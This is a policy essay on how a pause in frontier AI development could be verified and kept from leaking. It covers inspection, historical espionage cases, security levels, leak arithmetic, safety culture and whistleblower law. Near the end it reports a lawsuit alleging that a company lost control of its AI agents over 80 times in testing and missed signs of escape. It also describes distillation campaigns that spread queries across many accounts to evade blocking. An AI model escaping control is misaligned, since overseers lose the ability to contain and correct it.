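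The breakthrough came when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention came into force. He told British officials what to look for, and in January 1991 American and British inspectors visited four sites. Their hosts had cleaned equipment and restricted access to some areas, but an employee at the Vector institute in Siberia mentioned work on smallpox to an inspector. Senior staff then denied it. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the weapons programme had existed.

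Western governments knew about many of Biopreparat's institutes, but not what happened inside them. The case is a warning more about permitted work hiding prohibited work than about hidden buildings. Embedded evaluators who could read the records and talk freely to junior staff would have had a much better chance of discovering the prohibited work than visitors on a prepared tour. The Soviet government would almost certainly have refused to admit them, but that refusal would have been informative.

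### Whether one project per country is easier to inspect

A single project would be easier to inspect. Inspectors would deal with one management, one system of records and one staff list. A country that had given the project all its frontier work could also ban such work everywhere else. Inspectors would then not need to determine the purpose of a large training run they found outside the project. The project would need only one embedded team, whereas five companies would need five, drawn from what Charnock and colleagues describe as a small pool of experts.

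These advantages depend on the state's honesty. A government can help inspectors check private companies, but when the state owns the project, the same officials may control the laboratory, the records, the border and the punishment of anyone who discloses information. Much of the public evidence about American data centres comes from building permits and company documents, which Epoch AI combines with satellite images. A secret state project could withhold such documents, leaving outsiders with little more than the images.

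Central control also affects how many people will talk. If *k* people know about a violation and each has a probability *q* of revealing it in a given year, the chance that it stays secret for the year is

(1 − *q*)ᵏ.

If each of 500 people independently has a 0.5% chance of revealing secret work, the chance that nobody does is 8%. If harsh penalties and the lack of another employer reduce each person's chance to 0.05%, the chance that nobody does rises to 78%. These figures are invented, but Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, suggests that a state can make each person's chance of talking very small, even with thousands of staff, by telling most of them little and punishing those who talk.

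Merging a country's frontier projects would therefore make declared work easier to inspect, but also make undeclared work easier to hide. In Gan's terms, it could lower or raise the cost of monitoring, depending on whether the state gave inspectors real access. A merger would help inspectors most in a country where journalists, courts and an independent legislature can still expose the government, and least in a country where a secret project is most likely.

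Barnett and colleagues list moving the largest clusters into a few registered sites as one measure. This would bring many of the practical benefits of a merger, but each company would still have rivals with a reason to report it if it broke the pause.

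## Keeping models and methods from leaking during a pause

Competing companies have good reasons to report a rival that breaks a pause, but also to want its secrets. If a party outside the pause obtains the signatories' weights or methods, it narrows their lead during the pause. Stolen material also stays valuable for longer. Normally, a stolen copy of a leading model is out of date within months because the developer has trained a better one. During a pause, nobody is supposed to train a better one, so the copy stays at the frontier until the pause ends.

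Gan's formula for breakout time gives a rough idea of what security is worth. In it, *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that a follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and it was 0.132 in the example that gave 12 months. Leaks raise *δ* and security lowers it. If nothing else changes, the formula gives these results:

| How fast the follower learns from the leader | *δ* | Breakout time |
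|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast as in Gan's example | 0.264 | 8.2 months |
| As in Gan's example | 0.132 | 12 months |
| Half as fast | 0.066 | 16.4 months |
| Not at all | 0 | 29.5 months |

The longer times are overestimates, because a real follower would keep adding chips. Even so, closing every channel would give inspectors far more time to catch a violation. The formula doesn't cover stolen weights, because a follower that steals them reaches the frontier as soon as it has copied the files.

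Chinese developers seem to depend heavily on learning from American models and algorithms. AI Futures Project attributes much of their progress to these, so it expects them to take longer to catch up if the United States paused than the size of the American lead suggests.

### Weights, methods, outputs and people

| What gets out | What the recipient gains | What it still needs | Whether the owner can stop it |
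|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working copy of the model | Suitable chips | Yes, until the first copy escapes |
| Methods | Better models of its own, now and later | Chips, data and engineers | Only partly, because people remember them |
| Outputs | Material for training its own model | A reasonably good model to improve | Yes, by withdrawing the model from customers |
| Staff | Their knowledge and judgement | Chips, data and a salary to offer | Hardly at all in some places |

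**Weights** are the easiest of these to guard, because they are large files stored in a limited number of places. A company can cap the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold them. At one megabyte a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days, which might give monitors time to notice. The cap does not stop an employee from taking the weights on a portable drive, and it does not protect copies that the company itself gives out. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online.

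A pause makes unreleased models easier to protect, because few people need access to them when nobody is developing them further. Their owner could move the weights to storage with no network connection and divide the decryption key among several people. But models that serve customers have to stay online, often in several companies' data centres.

**Methods** are harder to protect. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways an AI developer's techniques could leak. Many have little to do with hacking, such as an engineer explaining an idea at a conference or a stranger reading it off a laptop screen. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords and former employees. Even the most valuable ideas can be easy to steal. The basic design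 of the transformer, on which nearly all language models rely, is simple enough to leak in a conversation at a party.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point out a newer risk, which is that AI assistants that can search a company's whole codebase may show employees secrets from projects they don't have permission to see. A company that separates its teams could undo the separation by giving them all the same assistant.

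A stolen method can be worth more than a stolen model because a developer can use the method in every later model. But the method is of little use to a group without the chips to train large models.

**Outputs** leak through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had made millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting in late 2024 or earlier. The companies allegedly spread the requests over many accounts and resellers, and switched routes automatically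 when a provider blocked one. CyberScoop reports that the agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a widely used, neutral technique.

Anthropic had published its own figures in February, reporting that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could reach that number in a few weeks, so a typical account might not have looked suspicious.

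These numbers measure how much the companies took, but not how much it helped them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as developers get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). During a pause, distillation can bring a follower close to the frozen frontier, but the follower has to do its own research to go much further.

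The design of the pause affects how quickly a follower gets that far. Under AI Futures Project's simplest option, companies would use all their compute to serve outside customers. This would increase the supply of answers and probably lower their price, making distillation easier. Blocking suspicious accounts would only partly help, because a distiller can also buy records of other customers' conversations. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as much harder to close. The surest defence is to keep the best models off the market, but companies that had already given up research for the pause would be reluctant to give up the revenue from those models too.

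**Staff** who leave take what they know with them. Most American frontier researchers work in California, where the law voids nearly all agreements that stop an employee from joining a competitor. English courts will enforce such an agreement if its terms are reasonable, so a London laboratory can sometimes make a departing researcher wait months before joining a competitor. Trade-secret law applies in both places, but it is easier to enforce against someone who copies files than against someone who remembers what worked. In 2024, for example, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of two Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The evidence included files he had uploaded to a personal account.

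A pause could increase this risk, since ambitious researchers with no models to train may accept an offer from a project that hasn't stopped. Signatories would have to keep paying them and give them interesting work, such as safety research. This would be expensive, but it would also make it easier to restart training.

### How secure the companies are

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues) defined five security levels that the industry still uses. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker a system can probably keep out.

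| Level | Attacker | Attacker's approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One specialist, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
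| SL5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

An insider may have far less money than a criminal group but already has access. The most capable states can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind that RAND's security level 4 (SL4) is meant to stop. RAND is less confident about SL5, which it says could "plausibly" keep out a state's best effort.

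Companies do not publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart judged that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3, and notes that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. AI Futures Project also considers American companies far from secure against states. The security standard Anthropic adopted in 2025 was not meant to stop a state programme that specifically targeted the company.

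These estimates agree that companies can probably keep out most criminals, but that a government that wanted to break a pause, or had never joined it, would have a good chance of getting in. No theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to be public knowledge, but this is weak reassurance because a competent spy can steal weights without leaving a trace, and a company that discovers a theft may not announce it.

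Better security takes a long time to build. To protect methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a top level of security with shielded, isolated buildings, government-style vetting, separate suppliers for separate teams, limits on travel and possibly on-site housing. Some of these measures could take years and need government help. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in 2026.

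Moving frontier research onto servers secure against states would be easier to justify during a pause. A common objection is that the move would halt training for months or years, but in a pause training has already stopped. AI Futures Project makes a similar argument for slowing down before a formal pause. If American companies race ahead with weak security, China may get each new capability soon after they do, so developing more slowly while rapidly improving security could give the American companies a larger lead. The first months of a pause would still be dangerous, because companies would start it with whatever security they already had.

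### One large target or several smaller ones

Merging companies might be a quicker way to protect models and methods. In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson give two reasons why a single Western project should be harder to steal from. It would have fewer security systems that could fail and more resources than any one company, probably including the government's best protection.

They also see several reasons to doubt that merging would improve security. It would signal to China that the United States considered AI decisive, which could provoke stronger attacks, and these might come before the new project had finished its defences. Some weaknesses depend on the number of people and buildings, so a very large project could be more exposed than several small ones. The US government could also protect several separate companies, or require them to meet a strict security standard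 to stay in a very profitable business, though compliance might be difficult to audit. New security technology could make good protection cheaper for everyone.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project would be harder to steal from but a more tempting target, and that it is unclear which effect would be larger. They expect that stronger defences would stop most criminals and smaller states, but that China would have the skill to keep trying and more reason to do so. Merging projects would therefore do more to stop models from spreading widely than to keep them from China. That is disappointing for a pause, because the follower with the shortest breakout time is probably Chinese.

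Readers of Forethought's note disagreed with parts of this. One replied that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. Another put invented numbers on the idea. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of robbing a single project. With three companies the thief might have to divide the effort, which lowers the chance to 33% for each, but the chance of robbing at least one is still

1 − 0.67³ ≈ 70%.

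For three companies to be as safe from theft as the single project, each would have to keep its risk of theft down to about 21%. This calculation assumes that all three have equally good models. If the company with the weakest security is also a year behind, a thief gains much less by stealing from it.

One author replied that it matters more whether each company's security is good enough than how it compares with a single project's. The author expected that the US government could bring two to five projects up to SL4, and perhaps SL5. If so, a government could protect today's leading developers without merging them, although it would have to choose which ones.

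A reader also objected that more projects mean more people who could leak secrets or spy. The author doubted this, because a government that merges companies to beat China will probably also hire more staff. For example, three laboratories with 100 employees each might become one project with 1,000.

The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people have access, just as a violation is harder to keep secret when more people know about it. If each person leaks independently with probability 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 18% for 2,000 people and 63% for 10,000. Merging five companies that each have 2,000 such people would leave the chance of at least one leak among them at 63%, because the total is 10,000 both before and after the merger. Over a two-year pause, the chance would be 86%.

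Merging therefore helps only if it reduces the number of people with access or the risk that each one poses. To get back to 18% a year, the merged project would have to limit access to 2,000 people, or use vetting and monitoring to reduce each person's risk to 1 in 50,000. If it did neither, it would be worse than the separate companies, because each leak could give away the best work of all five.

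### What the Manhattan Project kept secret

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a large-scale test of these ideas. From 1942 General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran it under one chain of command. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington state made plutonium, and Los Alamos designed the bombs, while universities and factories elsewhere did much of the remaining work. About 125,000 people worked on it at its peak in 1944.

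Groves wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. At Oak Ridge, operators kept the needles on their control panels in the right range without knowing that they were enriching uranium. Harry Truman did not receive a full briefing on the bomb until April 1945, after he became president. By then Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports on the Allied work for more than three years.

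Los Alamos was the main exception to this separation. The parts of a bomb had to work together, so the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves to let the scientists there discuss one another's problems, which they did at a weekly meeting. The people who best understood the whole design were therefore in one place, and two of them were independently helping the Soviet Union.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, had been spying on Britain's atomic project since 1941. He came to the United States with a group of British scientists whom Groves had accepted on the British government's assurance. Fuchs worked on uranium enrichment in New York and then moved to Los Alamos in 1944, so he saw two parts of the project that Groves had tried to keep apart. In June 1945, six weeks before the first test, he gave a courier a detailed description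 of the plutonium bomb, including its dimensions.

Theodore Hall, an American physicist who arrived at Los Alamos at 18, offered his help to Soviet agents in New York while on leave in October 1944. He described how explosives could compress plutonium until it detonated. Klaus Fuchs was also passing information from Los Alamos, and neither knew the other was a spy, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other.

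Historians have identified at least four people who passed on secrets from Los Alamos, despite its fences, armed guards and mail censorship. If about 4,000 people worked there for two years, that is one leak per 2,000 people a year, five times the rate in the sum above, without counting anyone who was never caught. The case of Klaus Fuchs, one of the four, also weakens the argument that merging projects removes the weakest link, because he was already a spy in the British project when joining the two efforts brought him into the American one.

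The first Soviet bomb, which exploded on 29 August 1949, was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. By most estimates, espionage saved the Soviet Union between one and two years. In 1951, a US congressional committee estimated 18 months or more, though some historians think it was less. The Soviet Union was short of uranium, and its leaders distrusted the stolen information so much that they had scientists repeat much of the work. With the stolen design, the Soviet Union took 32 months to get from its first reactor to its first nuclear explosion, compared with 31 months for the United States.

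Fuchs and Hall gave the Soviet government methods, but it still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Similarly, a country that stole AI methods but was short of chips would still have to get the chips. Stolen weights would be more like a finished bomb that the thief could copy at will. Even a leak of methods could wreck a pause, though, because a gain of 18 months is longer than the 12-month breakout time at the start of Gan's example.

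Secrecy did protect the project in one respect, because thousands of employees went home every night unable to give away anything important. A paused AI project could get a similar benefit by giving only a small group access to the weights and the best training methods. But a project that is still doing research, as a paced one would be, needs people who understand how the parts fit together, just as Los Alamos did. The restrictions also make it harder for employees to see dangers outside their own jobs.

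### Inspectors as a source of leaks

Verification further increases the number of people who could leak models and methods. An inspector who counts chips or checks cables learns little that a rival could use, but one who reruns training jobs may need the code, the data and the weights. Rival governments would also want some of their own people among the inspectors. If 20 inspectors could see the weights and each had a 5% chance of passing them on in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 64%, slightly higher than if 10,000 employees each had a 1 in 10,000 chance.

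There is precedent for this fear. In the 1990s, US intelligence officers used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications, as American newspapers reported in January 1999. The inspectors had left in December 1998, before American and British air strikes. Iraq's government, which had long called them spies, didn't let weapons inspectors back in until November 2002.

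If inspections leaked secrets, the country with the best models would lose the most, so it would want the most limited inspections, while its rivals would want the most thorough. A signatory that learned the leader's methods could not openly use them until the pause ended, but its breakout time (how long it would need to build a prohibited model if it broke the agreement) would shrink immediately.

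From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and international experts developed a technical method for inspecting plutonium from warheads without revealing how the warheads worked. A detector would measure the radiation from a closed container, a computer would compare the result with agreed limits, and the inspectors would see only a red or green light. The countries never put the system into regular use. One of the hardest problems was building a device that the host country trusted to reveal nothing else and the inspectors trusted to give true results.

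A sealed computer could rerun a sample of a developer's work and report only whether it matched the developer's records. Scher and Thiergart called this kind of trusted site a tall order. Until one exists, the parties could let inspectors see buildings, chips and connections, and let only a few people vetted by both sides see code and weights. This arrangement would reveal less about disguised research, but that information would matter less in a pause that switched most chips off than in one that left them running.

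Centralising a country's frontier research in a single project would sharpen the trade-off between inspection and secrecy, because inspectors could get everything they needed in one place, but a spy among them could steal it all. If the research were split between several companies, a different team could inspect each one, so that no inspector saw more than about a fifth of the country's frontier work, but this would need more of the scarce experts.

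### Research that nobody hides

A federated network that publishes its methods avoids most of this conflict. Inspectors can read the published papers, and a spy gains little that isn't already public. But outsiders can read the papers too. In Gan's terms, open publication makes *δ* high and keeps the gap between leader and follower small, so a pause would start with a short breakout time. If the network had also published weights, outsiders would have its best models from the first day. Researchers say China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026).

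Such a pause would have to depend almost entirely on controlling compute. It could work for a while if the signatories controlled enough of the world's chips, since training a frontier model takes chips as well as know-how. It would fail sooner if someone found a method that needed much less compute, because everybody would learn of it at once.

AI Futures Project proposes making all AI research public under an agreement between the United States and China, but would require a country acting alone to publish only safety research. This is partly because the United States would otherwise give away its methods and get nothing in return. AI Futures Project also says the choice depends on whether Chinese companies would steal those methods anyway. If they would, the United States would lose little by publishing, and inspection would be much easier. If American companies reached security level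 SL4 or SL5, they would have more to lose by publishing and might be less willing to do it.

A network can also try to stop publishing when a pause begins, but the silence may itself reveal information. In 1940 American physicists agreed to withhold papers on nuclear fission. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that such papers had stopped appearing in foreign journals and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

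## Safety culture and who can ask for a halt

Good security limits what employees know and whom they may talk to, which also reduces the number of people who can notice a danger and ask for work to stop. Whether those people speak up, and whether anyone listens, depends on safety culture. The International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, and people have since applied it to everything from posters to the values of chief executives. It is more useful for comparing laboratories if it refers to three things that an outsider could in principle observe:

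- people report hazards, including their own mistakes;
- those who report them keep their jobs and prospects;
- managers stop work because of a report, even when stopping is expensive.

A laboratory can have an excellent safety manual that nobody follows, and a director who sincerely cares about safety may never hear of a problem. Written policies and good intentions therefore don't amount to a safety culture. Counting reports can also mislead, since a laboratory with no reports may be very safe, or its staff may be too frightened to report problems. The time bad news takes to reach the laboratory's leaders is a measure that is harder to fake.

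Secrecy and fear make each other worse. Suppose that *k* people see a hazard, each independently reports it with probability *r*, and managers stop work with probability *m* if they receive at least one report. The chance of a halt is

*m* · [1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ].

Suppose ten people see the hazard, each has a 30% chance of reporting it, and managers always act on a report. The chance of a halt is then 97%. If fear cut each person's chance of reporting to 5%, the chance of a halt would fall to 40%. If the chance of reporting stayed at 30% but secrecy left only two people able to see the hazard, the chance of a halt would be 51%. Fear and secrecy together would reduce it to 10%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a secretive project needs its few informed people to be especially willing to speak.

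### Rival claims about structure

Competing companies have a reason to ignore warnings, because a company that stops may lose customers. But a researcher whose warnings are ignored can join a rival, and journalists, customers and regulators can compare the companies' behaviour.

Managers of a centralised state project don't risk losing customers, but they face deadlines from ministers or generals. Their staff may see objecting as disloyal, or risk prison for doing it in public. A national champion could face both commercial and state pressure, from investors who want growth and a government that wants secrecy.

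In a federated network, good practice spreads when people change jobs or funders adopt common rules, but each laboratory's director decides how seriously to take it. One careless laboratory can cause an accident even if the others are careful.

### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium cores for American nuclear warheads. The Department of Energy owned it, set its production targets, wrote most of its safety rules and checked whether the plant followed them. A contractor, Rockwell International, ran the plant and earned bonuses that depended largely on production.

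In 1982 Jim Stone, an engineer at the plant, warned that a plan to mix toxic sludge with cement would produce blocks that did not hold together. Rockwell went ahead, and laid Stone off in 1986. He went to the FBI in 1987. Many of the blocks did fall apart, though not for the reason he had predicted. On 6 June 1989 more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant, a weapons factory that belonged to another part of the government, to search for evidence of crimes.

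Safety problems, rather than the raid itself, stopped plutonium work at Rocky Flats that November, and officials meant to restart it. Inspectors then found about 28 kilograms of plutonium in the ventilation ducts, enough for several bombs. In January 1992, with the Cold War over, President George H. W. Bush cancelled the warhead that the plant was supposed to supply, and production never resumed. Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes that March and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals, although grand jurors had wanted them to.

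The case supports the worry that a state project will overlook its own hazards, since Stone's warning took seven years and a criminal investigation to have much effect. It is weaker evidence that outsiders can close a state project permanently, because by 1992 the government no longer needed the cores. A government that believed it was losing an AI race would be less willing to let a facility stay shut.

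### Reviewers inside the weapons complex

In 1988, the year before the raid, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board so that the Department of Energy would not be the only judge of its own safety. The board is an independent agency whose experts can enter the weapons sites and demand information. It cannot shut anything down, but it makes recommendations that the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject. A secretary who rejects one has to explain the decision to Congress and the press if an accident follows. The board also publishes its staff's weekly reports on the main sites.

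The government also uses its two design laboratories to check each other. It founded Livermore in 1952, partly to give Los Alamos a competitor. Since the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, each laboratory's designers have reviewed the other's warheads, and every year the directors report whether they still have confidence in the weapons. Designers at Livermore know enough to find a fault in a Los Alamos warhead and have little reason to hide it. A centralised AI project could copy this by keeping two teams, each with enough access and compute to test the other's models.

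But the reviewers look mainly at whether warheads are safe and will work, rather than how staff handle plutonium day to day. The review system was already in place when Los Alamos ordered its stand-downs in 2004 and 2013. For most of their history, the two laboratories also had the same funder and contractor, the University of California, so they could share the same bad habits.

### Joseph Rotblat's departure

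Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British group in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up. He asked to leave, and left on Christmas Eve. He is the only scientist known to have quit the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience.

According to Rotblat, security officers confronted him with a file of allegations that he was planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He showed that parts of it were false, but had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. They heard that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. He published a full account only in 1985.

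Rotblat's departure didn't slow the work, and the first test took place less than seven months later. Secrecy prevented him from starting an argument inside the laboratory, but it may not have been the main obstacle. He thought that most of his colleagues had few moral doubts at the time, and others wanted to see whether the bomb would work before debating its use.

### The CDC accidents of 2014

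The most useful biological evidence comes from two accidents at the CDC, the US public health agency. In June 2014, one of its high-containment laboratories sent anthrax samples to less protected laboratories after a treatment that was supposed to kill the bacteria. Some of the bacteria may have survived, and more than 70 employees may have been exposed, though none fell ill.

While investigating, the agency's leaders learned of an earlier mistake. A CDC influenza laboratory had contaminated a mild bird flu virus with the deadly H5N1 strain and sent it to a Department of Agriculture laboratory in March. Chickens there died unexpectedly, and on 23 May the department's scientists told the CDC laboratory about the contamination. The agency's leaders did not hear about it for about six weeks. An internal investigation found that the scientist who prepared the sample had spent 51 minutes on work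 that should have taken at least 90, and had probably been in a hurry.

On 11 July the CDC's director, Tom Frieden, stopped all transfers of biological material out of the agency's high-containment laboratories and closed the two laboratories responsible. Each of the other laboratories could resume transfers after a review of its procedures. The order halted one dangerous step, and most other research could continue.

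Outside experts then reviewed the CDC's laboratories. They found that leaders' commitment to safety had been inconsistent and insufficient at several levels, and that some staff feared the consequences of reporting an accident. The agency had written rules for all of this and helped to enforce the national rules on dangerous pathogens.

In December 2014 a CDC laboratory made another mistake and may have sent live Ebola virus to a less protected room. The agency's leaders heard about it the day staff discovered it. Reporting was far faster than after the earlier accidents, even though the director and the kind of organisation were the same.

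Labs that send each other samples can also catch each other's mistakes. Scientists at another institution discovered the bird flu contamination because the virus killed their chickens. AI companies rarely share unreleased models with one another, so they have fewer chances to do this. Their staff also have less personal reason to report mistakes, because a badly contained AI agent is more likely to harm strangers than to harm them, whereas someone who handles anthrax carelessly may be the first to fall ill.

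### What AI employees did in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* is the largest public request by AI employees for the means to slow down. Its 1,171 signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. About a third of the signatories, 394, are OpenAI employees, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government gets involved.

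The statement is good evidence that many people close to the work are worried, but it only weakly suggests that they can safely object. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. An employee who signed was agreeing with senior management and asking the government to act, rather than asking an employer to stop anything.

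Resigning is a greater personal sacrifice. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September with a public letter warning about the race to build more powerful AI. The letter had more than 100 million views within days, and three senators who had disagreed about AI backed the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). A month later, Coxon was due to testify to New York City's council, which was considering several AI safety bills (The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026)).

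Rotblat waited 40 years to tell his story, while Coxon could do so at once, partly because of private employment and social media. The resignation's effect on Anthropic is harder to judge. Amodei called for a slowdown within days, but gave other reasons, and the company did not stop training.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the end of September, OpenAI fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang had coined the term "pacing", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

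| | The employee's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | A manager said it was because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and nothing in writing | All three broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once |
| Balesni | The company said he talked too much to outside safety groups, but he never shared its intellectual property | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
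| Wang | The stated reason was access to an executive's email, which she had asked the IT department to remove | The dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out |

OpenAI confirmed the dismissals and called them a response to a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company has not published the details, and Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, found nothing concrete in either side's account to settle the matter. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule mainly against people it finds inconvenient.

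The dismissals affect other employees regardless of who is right. Korbak and colleagues write that policies for the investigation were developed as it went along, and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. In an internal memo that it gave to NPR, OpenAI "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and denied that it fires people for raising concerns. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but this did not happen, since METR was among the evaluators that the company agreed to admit in November.

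A pause would make this kind of dispute more common, because companies would have more reason to guard their models and inspectors would need frank answers from the people who understand them. Written rules about what employees may tell inspectors would protect both sides, and would need to be in place before the pause began.

There are other reasons to doubt OpenAI's safety culture. In January it fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). California's attorney general has since sued the company. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges a culture that puts growth before safety, and states that OpenAI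 admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape for weeks, and learned of the Hugging Face attack only from Hugging Face. No court has ruled on these claims.

Yet OpenAI has also twice stopped expensive work because of safety problems, which is the third sign of a good safety culture and the hardest to fake. Its organisation chart is less informative. In August, OpenAI paused some of its most important training. The same month, the Financial Times reported that it had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team (TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026)).

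### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws can make reporting safer, but they differ in who may report, what counts as a danger and who may hear about it.

| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Employees who manage serious AI risks; all employees for breaches of the law | Catastrophic risks, or a breach of the law | Managers and government |
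| New York | Employees and many contractors | A substantial and specific public danger, or a breach of the law | Managers and government |
| United Kingdom | Employees and many other workers | A danger to anyone's health or safety, or a breach of the law | Employers and regulators, and in limited cases the press |
| European Union | Workers, contractors and some others | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Employers and authorities, and in limited cases the public |

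California's law matters most because so many frontier researchers work there. Its 2025 AI act, SB 53, counts a risk as "catastrophic" only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that employees will struggle to judge whether a new and uncertain danger is large enough to qualify. It is also unclear which employees count as responsible for managing such risks. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections before the bill passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis, although AI companies often use contractors to test their models.

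The procedure favours employees more. Under the text published by FindLaw, an employee only has to show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and show the reports to their directors every quarter. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the employee's own lawsuit is a greater risk to the company.

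None of this would clearly have helped the three OpenAI researchers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knows of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. He has a point about secrets, since anyone could set up a safety organisation, but this concern applies less to an evaluator the company has invited in. If METR is to check a pause, the law could treat a conversation with METR like a report to a regulator. LawAI notes that California doesn't protect evaluators from retaliation either.

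No federal law covers AI whistleblowers in general. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law. A nearly identical June 2026 amendment to a defence bill would also cover contractors. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal, but neither had become law when they wrote in August.

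Someone who reported that a company was secretly breaking a voluntary pause would have uncertain protection, because breaking a promise to rivals is not a crime and one more training run may not meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk. But the California act requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and LawAI concludes that any employee can report a violation to the authorities. If a company wrote its commitment to pause into that framework, its staff could probably legally report a breach. This would take little effort, and a company that refused would give its rivals a reason to doubt its promise.

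### Refusing to do the work

An employee who reports a danger leaves the decision to stop work to someone else. Since 2007, workers at US nuclear weapons sites have had the right to stop work when they discover an imminent danger or another serious hazard to employees, and to decline a task they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. AI researchers have no equivalent right. California protects employees who refuse to break the law, but this doesn't cover refusing to train a more capable model, because that training is legal. OpenAI lets some teams pause a job, but this is company policy, not a legal right.

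*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers refuse together through a conditional pledge. Each would promise to leave capability work for an agreed number of months if enough researchers at every leading company also signed. Until then, a website would publish the number of signatures at each company without naming the companies. The pledge addresses the fear of stopping alone, which also keeps companies from pausing, and it doesn't need their managers' consent.

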